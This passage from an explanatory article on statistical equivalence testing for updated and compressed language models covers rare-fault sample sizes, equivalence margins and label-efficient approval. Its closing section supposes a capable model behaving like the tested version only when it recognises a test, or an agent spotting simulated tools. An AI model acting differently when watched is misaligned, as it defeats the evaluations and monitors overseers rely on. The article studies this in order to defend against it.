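| CKA: similarity between two tables of similarities | internal access | changes in how a layer represents inputs | how later layers use the information |
| Map distance: average distance between embedded replies | text alone | broad differences in content and style | rare faults; correctness |
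| Optional tool use: share of matching choices | records of agents' actions | habits that the task does not require | misuse of required tools |

Measures that need no correct answers are easy to run on real conversations, but they can't distinguish a correction from a new fault. Churn is also too sensitive for open-ended text, because almost every reply will be worded differently. *RADE* (2026) proposes counting only changes in the type of outcome, such as a switch from answering to refusing. This would catch the loss of refusals in a compressed copy but miss calculator hacking, where the model still gives an answer.

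### How large a test a rare fault requires

If a fault occurs independently in a small share of replies, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of seeing none:

chance of no faults = e^(−number of replies × fault rate)

The production model in the example produces an average of 3.52 faults in 10,000 replies, so a test of that size would miss the fault about 3 per cent of the time (e^(−3.52) ≈ 0.03). The development model produces an average of 0.17, so the same test would miss it about 84 per cent of the time (e^(−0.17) ≈ 0.84). A developer who finds nothing in the development model could easily conclude that the fault does not exist.

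The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate after a test with no failures. At 95 per cent confidence, the limit is the rate that would give only a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures, which is about 3 divided by the number of replies. After 10,000 replies without a failure, the limit is 30 per 100,000, nearly 18 times the development model's real rate of 1.7 per 100,000. The developer would need about 176,000 replies without a failure to bring the limit down to the real rate, and a model with that rate would have a 95 per cent chance of failing at least once in a test of that length.

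These calculations treat every reply as independent. If most of the sample came from one user's repeated requests, it would contain less information than its size suggests.

### Why "no significant difference" is not equivalence

Suppose the developer tests both models on 10,000 replies each and applies an ordinary significance test at the 5 per cent level. If the development model produces no faults, the production model must produce at least six for the difference to be significant. With the rates in the example, the test detects a difference only about 13 per cent of the time. The other 87 per cent of the time, the developer could truthfully report "no significant difference" between two models whose fault rates differ by a factor of 21. Testing fewer replies would make this result even more likely.

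*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) warns against releasing a model merely because nobody has found a significant decline. In an equivalence test, the developer instead first declares a margin, the largest difference it will accept, and then has to show that the real difference is smaller. The usual procedure uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out that the production model is worse by the margin or more, and the other to rule out that it is better by the margin or more. This amounts to checking that the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

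For example, suppose the margin is 2 points and the production model scores 0.5 points lower. It passes if the interval runs from −1.6 to 0.6 but fails if the interval runs from −2.4 to 1.4, although the difference is not statistically significant in either case. A difference can also be statistically significant but within the margin. *NOLLI* (2026) compared models' scores on English and Korean versions of the same puzzles. Four models showed significant differences, but none was larger than 4.8 points, and the margin was 10.

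In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original. None came with a numerical margin set in advance. Singh also collected 1,707 public comparisons of compressed models with their originals. The two scores were exactly equal in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right.

The number of questions required depends on how many answers flip:

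n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × flip rate / margin²

The typical flip rate for compressed models on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 14 per cent. At that rate, a comparison with a margin of 2 points needs 2,164 questions. Fewer answers flip on GPQA, a harder science test, so the same margin needs only 749. Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions needed.

Singh intends these numbers to give an 80 per cent chance of success when the models are equally good, but they are too low. Each one-sided test has an 80 per cent chance of passing, so both pass only about 60 per cent of the time. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 corrects this and raises the MMLU figure to about 3,000.

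If the models choose among fixed answers, a developer can sometimes approve an update without knowing the correct answers, because the gap between two models' error rates can't exceed churn. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) used this to approve 56 per cent of harmless updates without any labels. When labels were necessary, labelling only disagreements took a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for a random sample. The method does not cover open-ended replies that a judge has to grade. Its guarantee also depends on how large a difference in error rates the developer accepts. If the developer in the calculator example accepted a difference of 0.1 percentage points, it could approve the production model despite the 21-fold increase.

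### Choosing the margin

The retraining baseline helps a developer choose a realistic margin. If two runs of the same recipe typically differ by 1.5 percentage points in how often they refuse harmful requests, a margin of 0.5 points would reject many retrained copies, while a margin of 2 points would accept most of them if the test was large enough.

*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) tests whether pairs of language model designs have equivalent prediction error. Five of ten pairs passed with a margin of 0.02, and all ten passed with a margin of 0.03. Changing the random seed moved the error by 0.013 for one design and 0.003 for another. Both margins are larger than these seed differences, but they lead to different conclusions. A developer who chose the margin after seeing the results could pick the conclusion they preferred.

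Disagreement among human raters can also serve as a baseline. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because human raters typically disagree by more than that. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the tightest margin its data support instead of choosing one, so readers can decide whether it is tight enough for their purpose.

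If the baseline is wide, the company should base the margin on how much harm it can tolerate rather than on that range. Suppose repeated training runs produce fault rates from 1 to 40 per 100,000 replies. Both models in the example would fall within the baseline. But in a product with a million replies a day, the development model would cause about 17 faults a day and the production model about 352. If the company can tolerate no more than 50, it has to set the limit at 5 per 100,000.

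The company could then test the production model directly on 200,000 replies and accept at most four faults, which would keep the upper limit on the rate below 5 per 100,000. A model with a true rate of 1.7 per 100,000 would pass about 74 per cent of the time. A model with a rate of 35.2 would average about 70 faults and almost never pass. The test does not use the development model's results, because the recipe is too unstable to make them a reliable guide.

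Harm also depends on where the faults occur, and an overall average can hide a large decline on, say, medical questions. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* therefore sets a separate margin for each group of inputs. It also notes that the statistical guarantee can fail if a developer searches through many candidates using the same test data.

### Could a model differ only where nobody looks?

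All these measures use a limited set of inputs. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that their map puts two different models at a distance of zero if the models give equivalent replies to the chosen prompts. A capable model could match the tested version whenever it recognised a test and behave differently at other times. Adding more prompts of the same kind would not reveal this, because the model could recognise those too. CKA has the same weakness because it compares the models' representations of chosen examples. If none of the examples triggers the hidden behaviour, the CKA score may not change.

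Balachandran's method runs the old and new models on the same live requests, so the new model has no artificial test to recognise. If a developer compares the two models' decisions on 100,000 randomly chosen requests and finds no disagreement, it can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that they disagree on fewer than about 3 in 100,000 such requests. This holds however capable the new model is, provided it behaves the same way when its answers take effect.

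That condition may fail for agents. Two agents can't both delete the same file, so one of them may have to work with simulated tools, and it might recognise that they are simulated. The guarantee also fails if requests change or if the model's behaviour changes on a particular date, and the sample may not contain a very rare trigger.

*Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) addresses the related difficulty that a useful update should change some answers. Before training, the developer declares which kinds of input the update should affect, then tests whether the updated model agrees with the original on other inputs. A developer that wants to improve a model's programming could require its medical answers to stay the same. Declaring this in advance makes it harder to dismiss an unexpected change as part of the improvement, but the developer still has to sample the inputs outside the declared area.

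Releasing the tested weights on an identical serving system answers the objection more fully, because an exact copy responds to every input as the original would, including inputs nobody has tried. But if the original behaves differently when it recognises a test, the copy will too.

There is little reason to suspect that an ordinary classifier of payments or images recognises tests, and a large random sample of real inputs is usually good evidence. But if an agent often recognises tests and could cause serious harm with a single action, even perfect agreement on the tested inputs is not enough to justify removing its monitors and the limits on its actions.
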